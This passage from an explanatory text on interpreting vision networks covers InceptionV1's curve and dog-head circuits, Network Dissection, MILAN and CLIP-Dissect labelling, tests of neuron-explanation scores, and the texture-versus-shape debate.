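Without the negative weights, the cross would score as high as the corner. The bias makes the unit require both edges, at least when the edges have strength 1. But if the contrast doubles, a single edge that starts at the centre gives 2 − 1 = 1, the same as the complete corner at normal contrast. Units in conv2d2 also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shapes.

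Rotating both kernels by 90 degrees and swapping the channels gives a top-right corner detector. The channels are swapped because a horizontal edge becomes vertical when it turns. A network that detects a shape at many angles can therefore contain many rotated copies of one set of weights, a property called equivariance. Equivariance makes a large circuit much easier to describe, because a person who understands one copy more or less understands the rest.

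### The kernel between two curve units

The real curve units follow the same principle with more cells. A 5 × 5 kernel connects an early curve unit in mixed3a to a curve unit in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. Each positive cell adds to the mixed3b unit's value if a small curve lies along the larger one at that point, so the unit sums evidence along the whole curve.

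If the early unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If its orientation is only slightly different, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve that it matches better. From one curve unit in the family to the next, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the curve. The training objective does not involve tangents, so this regularity is hard to explain unless the units are combining curves. It also provides a check on the early units' labels that is independent of the photographs, because if the labels were wrong, there would be no reason to expect the weights to line up this way.

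InceptionV1 does not store these 5 × 5 kernels as such. To save computation, a 1 × 1 convolution first reduces mixed3a's 256 channels to a bottleneck of 32, and the 5 × 5 convolution takes its input from the bottleneck. Write $A_{m,c}$ for the weight from channel $c$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $B_{k,m}(\delta)$ for the weight from there to unit $k$ at cell $\delta$ of the window. The exact computation is

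$$z_k(p)=b_k+\sum_{m,\delta}B_{k,m}(\delta)\,\max\!\Big(0,\;b_m+\sum_c A_{m,c}\,x_c(p+\delta)\Big).$$

Without the inner ReLU, the two steps would merge into one, with kernels

$$w_{k,c}(\delta)=\sum_m B_{k,m}(\delta)\,A_{m,c}.$$

Voss and colleagues call these expanded weights, and the curve-shaped kernels are an example. They are useful because the bottleneck channels are harder to interpret than the wider layers on either side. A bottleneck represents so much information with so few channels that a single channel often responds to several unrelated things. One can expand weights over several layers in the same way. In practice, the researchers calculate them as gradients through a copy of the network with its non-linear steps removed or replaced.

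Ignoring the ReLU can make expanded weights very misleading. When a later unit adds the outputs of two opposite edge filters, for example, the filters' expanded weights cancel, which wrongly suggests that the edge has no effect. Much the same happens with unit 345 of mixed3b, which detects boundaries through earlier units that respond to a change of texture in either direction. Its expanded weights to the texture channels that feed those earlier units nearly cancel. For such units, Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the gradient for a particular image, or at the largest gradient that any image can produce.

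### Writing the curve circuit by hand

Researchers who have read the algorithm correctly should be able to write it themselves, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report doing so in *Curve Circuits*. They set the weights of an artificial network according to their understanding of the circuit, without copying InceptionV1's. According to Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a short Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. As in the trained network, edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into full curves. At each step, the positive weights lie along the tangents of the new shape. The result has around 50,000 parameters, but the description is short because rotation accounts for so many of them.

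The hand-written curve units approximated the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. However, they are less robust to variations in colour and texture.

A badly mistaken account probably could not have passed this demanding test. The result shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect clean curves roughly as InceptionV1 does, but not that InceptionV1 uses nothing else. The lost tolerance for colour and texture suggests that some of the weights the account leaves out also have a function.

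### Factoring the weights of many channels

A unit in a deep layer has kernels from hundreds of channels, far too many to look at one at a time. One way to summarize them is to look for groups of channels whose kernels have the same spatial pattern. Voss and colleagues use a one-sided form of non-negative matrix factorization:

$$w_{k,c}(\delta)\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}S_{k,r}(\delta)\,F_{r,c},\qquad F_{r,c}\ge 0 .$$

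Each factor $r$ consists of a list $F_r$, which gives every input channel a weight of zero or more, and a grid $S_{k,r}$ for each unit $k$, whose entries can be positive or negative. With $R=3$, one can display a unit's three grids as the red, green and blue of a single small picture. The picture shows at a glance whether the weights have a spatial structure, but not what the unit detects. With a different choice of $R$, one can synthesize an image for the combination of channels in $F_r$ to find out what those channels have in common.

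The method works best on an unexpected family of units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. Photographs that strongly activate them include a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers against blurred backgrounds. The units seem useful because a camera usually focuses on the object rather than the background. They also respond where there is no object boundary, for instance to the text of a watermark.

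The network could build such a unit in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that already respond to a change of texture in some direction, or it could place a general fine-texture signal on one side and a general smoothness signal on the other. The weights are more consistent with the second. Two factors summarize most of the large weights from conv2d2, and the same two recur across the family. In tests with drawn wave patterns, one factor responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, both largely regardless of angle. In each unit's spatial grids, one factor is positive where the other is negative, and the angle of the dividing line varies from unit to unit. With two factors, the 15 × 192 = 2,880 kernels between conv2d2 and these units reduce approximately to two lists of channels and 30 grids, two per unit.

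The researchers recovered similar factors from networks without a bottleneck, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on InceptionV1's bottleneck forcing the weights through a small number of channels. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest weights from the texture family, eight help detect boundaries. Unit 345, for example, has positive weights for a vertical change of texture, whichever side is smooth, along with weights for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

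Factoring also has drawbacks. For a boundary unit, a single factor can contain both directions of texture change, so the factor is no easier to interpret than a unit with two meanings. The factors also don't correspond to the single channels that the ReLUs act on. And if every unit has its own factors, it is hard to say how the units fit together.

### An absence of colour

Some units respond to what is missing. One in mixed3a is active for black-and-white regions, and almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour units. With colour inputs $c_1,\dots,c_n$, its behaviour is roughly

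$$a=\max(0,\;1-c_1-c_2-\dots-c_n),$$

where the 1 stands for whatever keeps the unit active by default. Any strong colour reduces the value to zero. In logical terms the unit computes NOT ($c_1$ OR $c_2$ OR …). A synthesized image of such a unit is merely grey, and the photographs could suggest many things, such as old portraits or snow. The weights settle the matter more directly than either. In the next layer, mixed3b's unit 208 combines several of these units into a detector for a black-and-white centre. Its expanded weights two layers back show the same thing in simpler form, namely inhibition by colour in the middle of the window.

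### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and it has many units for dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that detects these heads over four layers. In the first three layers, separate units respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, with positive weights along each pathway and negative weights between the two. In the fourth, a unit receives positive weights from both pathways and responds to a head facing either way.

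A simplified version shows what the negative weights do. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence before its ReLU, the final unit receives

$$\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l)=\lvert l-r\rvert .$$

The value is high when the evidence clearly favors one direction and zero when it supports both equally. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts would support both directions equally, so it has little effect. The real circuit only resembles this, and it also has more direct routes from the parts of a head to the final unit.

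The spatial weights fit the description. Units that detect a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. Where the pathways join, the positive regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout is at the same point in both cases.

In this circuit, the dog unit depends on the arrangement of parts as well as on fur, which receptive fields alone could not show. Olah also reports that deleting the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that face right. InceptionV1 therefore uses this pathway to classify at least some images.

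A car detector in mixed4c has a similar layout, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its 5 × 5 grid and for wheels in the lower part. Synthesizing an image from the input weights at each cell shows this layout without the need to choose channels by hand. The next layer, however, spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs.

### Seven arguments and what they leave open

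Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that some units detect curves. Four are based on the units' responses. Images synthesized to activate these units contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them strongly. The units respond as expected to drawn curves, and rotating an image shifts activity from one unit to the next. The other three arguments are based on the network's weights. The incoming weights form a curve-detecting algorithm, later units that receive strong input from the curve units respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes, and weights set by hand reproduce much of the units' behaviour.

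The experiments with human subjects give reason not to rely on synthesized images and top photographs alone. But the photographs used here cover the whole range of activation, and the drawings vary one property at a time. None of the four tests of responses can rule out that a unit also fires for a stimulus nobody showed to the network. The weights help because a second cause of firing would need weights of its own, and the researchers found no sign of one among the large weights. The argument from later units is weaker, since it relies on labels for those units that come from the same methods. Olah and colleagues claim only that any secondary causes must be rare or weak.

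But each curve unit also has many small weights, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these matter. After expansion, a 5 × 5 filter over 256 channels has 6,400 weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 large weights of 1 detect the curve, 6,000 small ones are each 0.02 or −0.02, and every input is 1. The large weights add 20. If the signs of the small ones are random, they typically add or subtract only about 1.5. But if an image activates just the 3,000 inputs with positive small weights, these add 60, three times as much as the large weights. The effect of the small weights therefore depends on whether they are coordinated, and looking at them one at a time won't reveal that.

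There is some evidence from AlexNet that a small fraction of connections can perform most of a function. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that scores each connection by its contribution to one of the 1,000 category outputs and removes the lowest-scoring ones. The median circuit needed only 5 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned network's score on a test of how well the circuit can replace the original output. However, 5 per cent of AlexNet's connections is still far more than a person can read, and these circuits were found for category outputs rather than curve units.

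The other objection is that the researchers chose their cases. Ten curve units are only about 2 per cent of the 480 units in mixed3b. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. That is far more than a few selected examples, but it leaves most of the network unexplained, and the team spent months on some of those units and only a few minutes on others. Even in mixed3b, many units represent something between a simple shape and a part of an object. Some, for example, respond partly to animals' bodies and partly to many other things. The texture-contrast units are evidence against a narrower version of the objection, that researchers only find features they already had in mind, but they don't show that the typical unit has a circuit as clean as the curve units'.

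### Other networks

Olah and colleagues found curve units in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19, a version of ResNet-50, and every other serious vision network they examined carefully. They call this evidence anecdotal. Two units that seem alike may detect different things. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to find the same features across several layers of both networks, and then the same weights between those features.

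The texture-contrast units come closest to meeting this standard. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports them as single units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the same version of ResNet-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network's layers. The paper also factors the units' incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, and each time finds one fine-texture factor and one smooth factor with nearly opposite spatial patterns. An AlexNet trained on photographs of places has some candidate units too. So both the units' response and the way they are built recur across networks, though the evidence on how they are built covers only one step of the circuit.

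All of these networks are convolutional, and most were trained on ImageNet. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied three vision transformers, one of them trained on ImageNet's labels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them by a mechanism called attention, instead of sliding filters over feature maps. The researchers annotated 200 features in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. These features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active entries of a larger learned dictionary.

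Colours and lines dominated the early layers, and objects and their parts became more common in later ones. In the second layer of the network trained with labels, Kim and colleagues found directions that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered all angles. The training data can explain part of this agreement with InceptionV1, but the two architectures have too little in common to explain it. Similar responses don't prove that the weights behind them follow the same tangent rule.

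The agreement is also about features rather than units. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people outside the field rated the directions as more interpretable than the transformers' single units in every layer. At least one early feature also reflects the architecture. A direction in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner that fits inside one patch, but not to the same corner spread across several patches. The invented corner unit above has no such restriction, because a convolution applies its kernels at every position.

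## Do units match concepts that people can name?

Studying every unit of a network as closely as the curve units would take far too long. To label them all, a program has to compare each one with a list of named concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known way to do this. The method treats each feature map as a rough outline of something in the image and measures how well it matches outlines that people have drawn.

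### From a feature map to a label

The method needs images with labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. They give the total as 1,197 concepts, but these counts add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words occur in more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most other labels apply to particular pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

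For each unit $k$, the program then takes five steps:

1. It runs the network on every image and finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images.
2. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image. Each value goes to the centre of its receptive field, and weighted averages of neighbouring values fill the gaps.
3. It marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
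4. It compares this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$, over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

5. It gives the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, and counts the unit as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

The score in step 4, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one covers. Not every image has labels of every kind, so the sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$.

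Suppose the images contain a million pixels, of which cars cover 20,000. A unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, and 2,000 of these lie on cars. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{2{,}000}{5{,}000+20{,}000-2{,}000}\approx 0.087,$$

which is more than twice the cut-off. Yet 60 per cent of the unit's mask lies on something else, and the mask misses nine tenths of the car pixels.

A unit can pass with a much poorer match. For a concept that covers 5,000 pixels, an overlap of 385 pixels is enough, which is less than 8 per cent of the unit's mask. This is still about 15 times the 25 pixels expected by chance, so a passing unit has some real association with its concept, though "detector" is a strong word for a unit that matches so poorly.

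However, the method itself causes some low scores. Because the threshold keeps the mask small, even a unit that fired only on cars could score at most 5,000/20,000 = 0.25 in the example. The maps are also too coarse to show the outline of a lamp. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 14 × 14 map covers a 224 × 224 image, so each value represents a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

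### Concepts by layer, architecture and task

Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by the number of distinct concepts its units match, rather than by the share of units that pass. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives enough detail to calculate a minimum share for one layer. The study examined a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It used a threshold of 1 per cent instead of 0.5, and took its masks from a segmentation network, which labels the pixels of any image automatically. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit gets only one label, so at least 93 units, or 18 per cent, passed. The true share is higher, because some concepts matched several units.

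People find many more units interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) studied an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. Raters had described the image patches that excited each unit most, and other raters judged whether the descriptions were valid. The researchers then mixed the valid descriptions with Network Dissection's labels for the same units and asked raters whether each one fitted most of the patches.

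| | Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Conv. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
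| Votes that the human description fits (%) | 82 | 76 | 83 | 82 | 91 |
| Votes that Network Dissection's label fits (%) | 37 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 71 |

Colours and textures account for nearly all the describable units in the first layer and 18 per cent of those in the fifth, where objects make up 59 per cent. This broadly agrees with the usual account of a hierarchy. An intermediate stage of parts is harder to find, since units for parts don't outnumber units for objects in any layer. In the VGG-16, the number of matched parts peaked two layers before the end, but at only 25, compared with 22 in the last layer.

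The table also contains some doubtful entries. Two first-layer units count as object units, although their receptive fields are only 11 pixels wide. Raters rejected Network Dissection's labels for both.

Among networks trained on the same images, ResNet matched the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and AlexNet. VGG matched the most relative to the number of units in the layer, so part of ResNet's lead comes from having more units. When Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 units, the number of distinct concepts rose while accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more concepts.

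Networks trained to recognize scenes had units that matched more concepts than those of networks trained on ImageNet, probably because recognizing a kitchen or a street involves recognizing several objects. But the choice of concepts may exaggerate the difference. Many of Broden's labels come from a collection of scenes, and ten units that respond to ten different breeds of dog might all count as the single concept "dog".

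Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many units that matched textures and few that matched objects. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no units that matched colours, as expected, since its inputs contain no colour. Batch normalization considerably reduced the number of matched concepts, although accuracy rose slightly. Rotating the layer's axes also reduced the number of matched concepts, which is some evidence that individual channels are the right objects to label.

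The clearest success is a unit that matches a concept the network was never trained to label. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 matched airplanes with a score of 0.09. None of the 365 scene categories is "airplane", though scenes in several, such as "airfield" and "hangar", often contain one. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, whose photographs the network had not seen. A threshold on the unit's activation separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent (the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it).

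### A cat detector that responds to whiskers

Network Dissection's best match for unit 372 in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer is "cat", but on closer inspection the unit appears to respond to whiskers that point left.

A unit that detects whiskers can be labelled "cat" because of how the score is calculated. Suppose the unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, all of them on whiskers, and cats cover 50,000 pixels. Every whisker pixel is also a cat pixel, so the score for "cat" is 5,000/50,000 = 0.10, well above the cut-off. If the list has no entry for whiskers, "cat" may well score highest. No entry could specify that the whiskers point left, because Broden's creators deliberately merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top".

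Other units in mixed3b have the same problem. The photographs that activate them most suggest familiar types, such as curve, boundary or eye detectors, but their best match is a weak one, to an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. The program has to choose each unit's best match from a list, and with the cut-off at 0.04, a slight tendency for curves to occur on a certain object can be enough to match a curve detector to that object.

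The program's label sometimes differs from how people describe the same pattern. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, the program's label was "crosswalk" and people wrote "horizontal lines". For another, the label was the texture "chequered" and people wrote "windows". A single label can also be incomplete, because some units respond to more than one kind of thing. One GoogLeNet unit responds to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

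The 2020 study replaced human labels with a segmentation network, which allowed a larger list of concepts but added the network's errors. For objects, the network's average intersection over union with human labels was only 23.4 per cent.

### Does an object unit detect the object?

A unit may be a poor detector of an object even when nearly all its top images show that object. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) measured how well units would perform as detectors. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 59 of the 60 photographs that activated unit 1199 most strongly showed monarch butterflies. An earlier criterion required three quarters of a unit's top images to share an object, so unit 1199 counted as a monarch detector. But those 59 photographs were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset, and 72 monarchs did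 not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to the level that best balanced hits against false alarms caught most of the monarchs, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the photographs above that level showed something else.

Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and a VGG-16. On average, photographs of buses activated these units more than other photographs did. But for one unit, none of the 60 photographs that activated it most belonged to a bus category. They conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

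This result and the one for the airplane unit can both be true, because a unit can carry a lot of information about a rare category and still be useless as a detector on its own. Suppose the airplane unit's threshold correctly classifies 85.6 per cent of airplanes and 85.6 per cent of everything else. A set of 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, contains two airplanes. On average, the unit would correctly flag about 1.7 photographs and wrongly flag about 144, so only about 1 per cent of the photographs it flags would show airplanes.

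The standard is also stricter than it looks, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm. A network also does not need any single unit to identify an object on its own, since later layers combine many units. Gale and colleagues call the definition of "object detector" a matter of terminology, and accept that unit 1199 responds to some feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. It is safest to read "Unit 150 detects airplanes" as shorthand for "a high value of unit 150 is evidence of an airplane".

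### Descriptions in free text

A fixed list of single words cannot express a preference for grass near animals, as opposed to grass in general. One unit in a scene network has this preference, according to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a method called MILAN for writing such descriptions. Human annotators first described what the most exciting image regions had in common for about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. The researchers then trained one model to estimate $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the set of regions $E$ with the words $d$, and another to estimate $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any unit. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

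$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),\qquad \lambda=0.2.$$

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose the first model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "dog noses" 0.06. An ordinary captioning program would choose "animals". But if people use "animals" for 5 per cent of all units and "dog noses" for 0.1 per cent, the scores are about −1.70 for "animals" and −1.43 for "dog noses", so the method chooses "dog noses".

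The researchers used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, to compare the descriptions with those of human annotators. On an ImageNet-trained AlexNet whose units were not used to train MILAN, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24. For a ResNet-152, the scores were 0.35 and 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours MILAN, because it was trained to imitate the annotators' descriptions, while Network Dissection can only output a word or two. MILAN's mistakes included calling brass instruments noodle dishes and describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted regions. For a unit that responded to dogs' faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. The paper presents these scores as a check on the trained models, not as direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable.

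MILAN also depends on its annotations, which, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, limits its use on other kinds of task. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided collecting any by using CLIP, the network that matches images to text. Their program calculates how well each image in a large collection matches each of 20,000 common English words. It then looks for the word that fits the images on which the unit is most active:

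$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_i\log\!\big(1+p_i\,[\,p(t\mid x_i)-1\,]\big)-\log p(t).$$

Here $p(t\mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x_i$, and $p(t)$ estimates how well the word fits the layer's units in general. The weight $p_i$ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most strongly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. Keeping $p_i$ below 1 prevents one odd image from ruling out a word. If CLIP assigns the word a probability of 0 for the hundredth image, that image's term is log 0.03 ≈ −3.5 instead of minus infinity.

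Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took less than four minutes, compared with over four hours for Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on the units of the final layer, each of which corresponds to a known class. The program chose the right name for 95 per cent of these units when its word list consisted of the 1,000 class names. This is an easy case, because training forces each of those units to respond to one nameable class. The researchers also checked the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and judged them a good match in 65.5 per cent of cases on average.

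The program correctly labelled 22 of the 59 bird units in the final layer using a collection of images that included no birds. It identified the unit for little blue herons, for example, from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Apparently the classifier and CLIP both represent certain dolphins as slightly similar to herons. The label therefore depends on the two networks having similar associations. Where they differ, CLIP's associations could produce a confident label for something that the unit does not respond to. The method also reduces each feature map to its mean, which discards the information about position that Network Dissection uses, and its labels are sometimes higher-level than the evidence warrants.

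Oikarinen and Weng also compared the labels with the network's weights. Units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer tended to have labels similar to the names of the classes they feed most strongly. This is a useful check because the program never uses those weights. But over all 2 million weights, the correlation between weight and label similarity was only 0.12, so the weight between two units is a poor predictor of whether their labels match.

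Later methods have changed where the words come from and which images the labelling model sees. *DeViL* (2023) trained a new describer on MILAN's annotations and raised the average BERTScore from 0.362 to 0.382, but an existing captioning program trained on the same data reached 0.381. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends logical combinations of concepts, such as "water OR river", beyond a fixed list of concepts. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the evidence for a label and applies this to channels of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise proposed labels over several rounds, without additional training. The choice between these methods depends on how one scores an explanation.

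### Two tests for the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all existing scores fit one framework. For a set of images, let $a_k$ be the list of unit $k$'s activations, and let $c_t$ be a list that records where the concept $t$ is present. A score is then a function $s(a_k,c_t)$. The studies differ in this function, in who or what decides that the concept is present, in whether they compare pixels or whole images, and in the images they use.

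The researchers illustrate the problem using a unit that responds to pets. It is active for images of two dogs and a cat, but not for images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Explanation | Recall: share of activating images that show the concept | Precision: share of images with the concept that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
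| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog". (Gale and colleagues use "precision" for what the table calls recall, because they treat the unit as predicting the concept and not the reverse.)

The two tests generalize this example. The missing labels test takes a correct concept and deletes a random half of its labels, which makes the concept too specific. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes the concept too general. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass a test, Oikarinen and colleagues required a score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units. They applied the tests to real units from vision and language models, and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

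Five of the 18 scores passed both tests: intersection over union, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed the extra labels test, precision failed the missing labels test, and ordinary accuracy failed both. The weighted score that CLIP-Dissect uses passed with some settings and failed with others.

Rarity explains most of the failures. For example, a unit might be active on only five of 10,000 images, the same five that show the concept. If five other images are wrongly given the label, accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, a smaller drop than required. Intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5, because it ignores the thousands of images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

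These results affect several studies discussed above. Raters who judge whether a label fits a unit's strongest images are measuring recall, so those in the Network Dissection studies could have approved labels that were far too general. The experiments in which people chose which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly have a similar weakness, since Oikarinen and colleagues class the 2023 version as closely related to a score that failed the extra labels test. Correlation also failed that test when half of the images came from the unit's strongest activations, a common way to reduce labelling. Tests that generate new images from a description instead favour descriptions that are too specific.

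In a separate comparison, the researchers used units with known functions to test how reliably each score ranked the right explanation above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation probably did better because the other two scores apply a threshold, which discards the difference between weak and strong activations.

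Network Dissection's score passes the tests, yet it labelled a whisker unit "cat". A sound score must pass them, but passing doesn't guarantee that the explanation it ranks first is right. A score can only rank the explanations that someone proposes, and "cat" may have been the best on the list. The tests also apply mainly to the choice of formula, and no formula can correct for wrong labels $c_t$ or for images that never show whiskers without a cat.

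### The object or its texture?

As with whiskers, a fur detector can be mislabeled "dog" because fur lies inside a dog's outline. People can make this mistake too, as with the InceptionV1 unit whose synthesized image suggested a dog's head.

When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concepts. The other 117 changed, one of them from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18, while only 13 units moved to a similar type of object. Many units with object labels may therefore depend on simpler properties that several objects share. But this evidence is indirect, because the retraining altered the weights and so the result shows what was easy to reuse rather than what the units responded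 to before.

Most of the debate has been about whole networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, whereas standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks recognize objects largely by texture.

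Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a forced choice between cues is a poor measure of how much a network relies on each. If, hypothetically, texture added 1.0 to the network's score for one class and shape added 0.9 to its score for another, the network would choose the texture class every time. It would appear to ignore shape, even though it used both cues almost equally.

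Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how this affected people and networks. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning shape within small regions rather than the overall outline. Newer training methods and architectures, including ConvNeXt, reduced this reliance substantially. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

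The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A network that relies on the shapes of ears and eyes, but not on how they fit together, could fail to recognize a cat by its outline and still lose much of its accuracy when small shapes are removed. The distinction between shape and texture also depends partly on scale. A single curved stroke is a local shape, but a thousand of them side by side form the texture of fur. Any method that smooths away texture is likely to also remove some small edges, so the result depends on where the researchers separate texture from shape.

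Neither result can show what a particular unit detects, because the network's answer depends on a weighted sum over many units. Suppose nine units respond to texture and each adds 1 to the score for "elephant", while a tenth responds to shape and adds 10 to the score for "cat". The network outputs "cat", although nine of its ten units detect texture. Whole-network results do constrain the units as a group. If accuracy collapses when local shape disappears, some units that contribute to the output must respond to local shape. These might be the units labelled "dog" or unlabelled ones beside them, and we would have to remove units to find out which ones the network needs.

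The same manipulations can test a single unit's label if one records that unit's activation instead of the network's classification. If a "dog" unit stays active when the parts of the dog are rearranged but stops responding when its coat is smoothed, "fur" is a better label. If the unit responds to a smooth plastic dog but not to a fur rug, that supports the original label in a way that Network Dissection's score cannot. For the dog-head units in InceptionV1, the spatial arrangement of the weights already suggests that they respond to more than fur. Researchers have examined few of the thousands of automatically labeled units this closely.

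## Is the meaningful unit a channel or a direction?

Network Dissection labels channels. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that there was no good reason to prefer them, because random weighted combinations of deep units looked just as meaningful to the eye as single units. If that were generally true, a layer's feature space could be meaningful even though its axes were no more meaningful than other directions, and the "airplane unit" would be an accident of where the researchers looked.

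Bau and colleagues tested whether the meaningful unit is a channel or a direction in 2017 by rotating the axes. They took the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, and replaced the activations $f(x)$ at every position with $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space. Then they ran Network Dissection on the new axes as if they were units. The rotated axes matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. With partial rotations, the count fell further as the rotation grew.

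The rotation loses no information, because one can undo it before applying the rest of the network, $g$:

$$g(Q^\top Qf(x))=g(f(x)).$$

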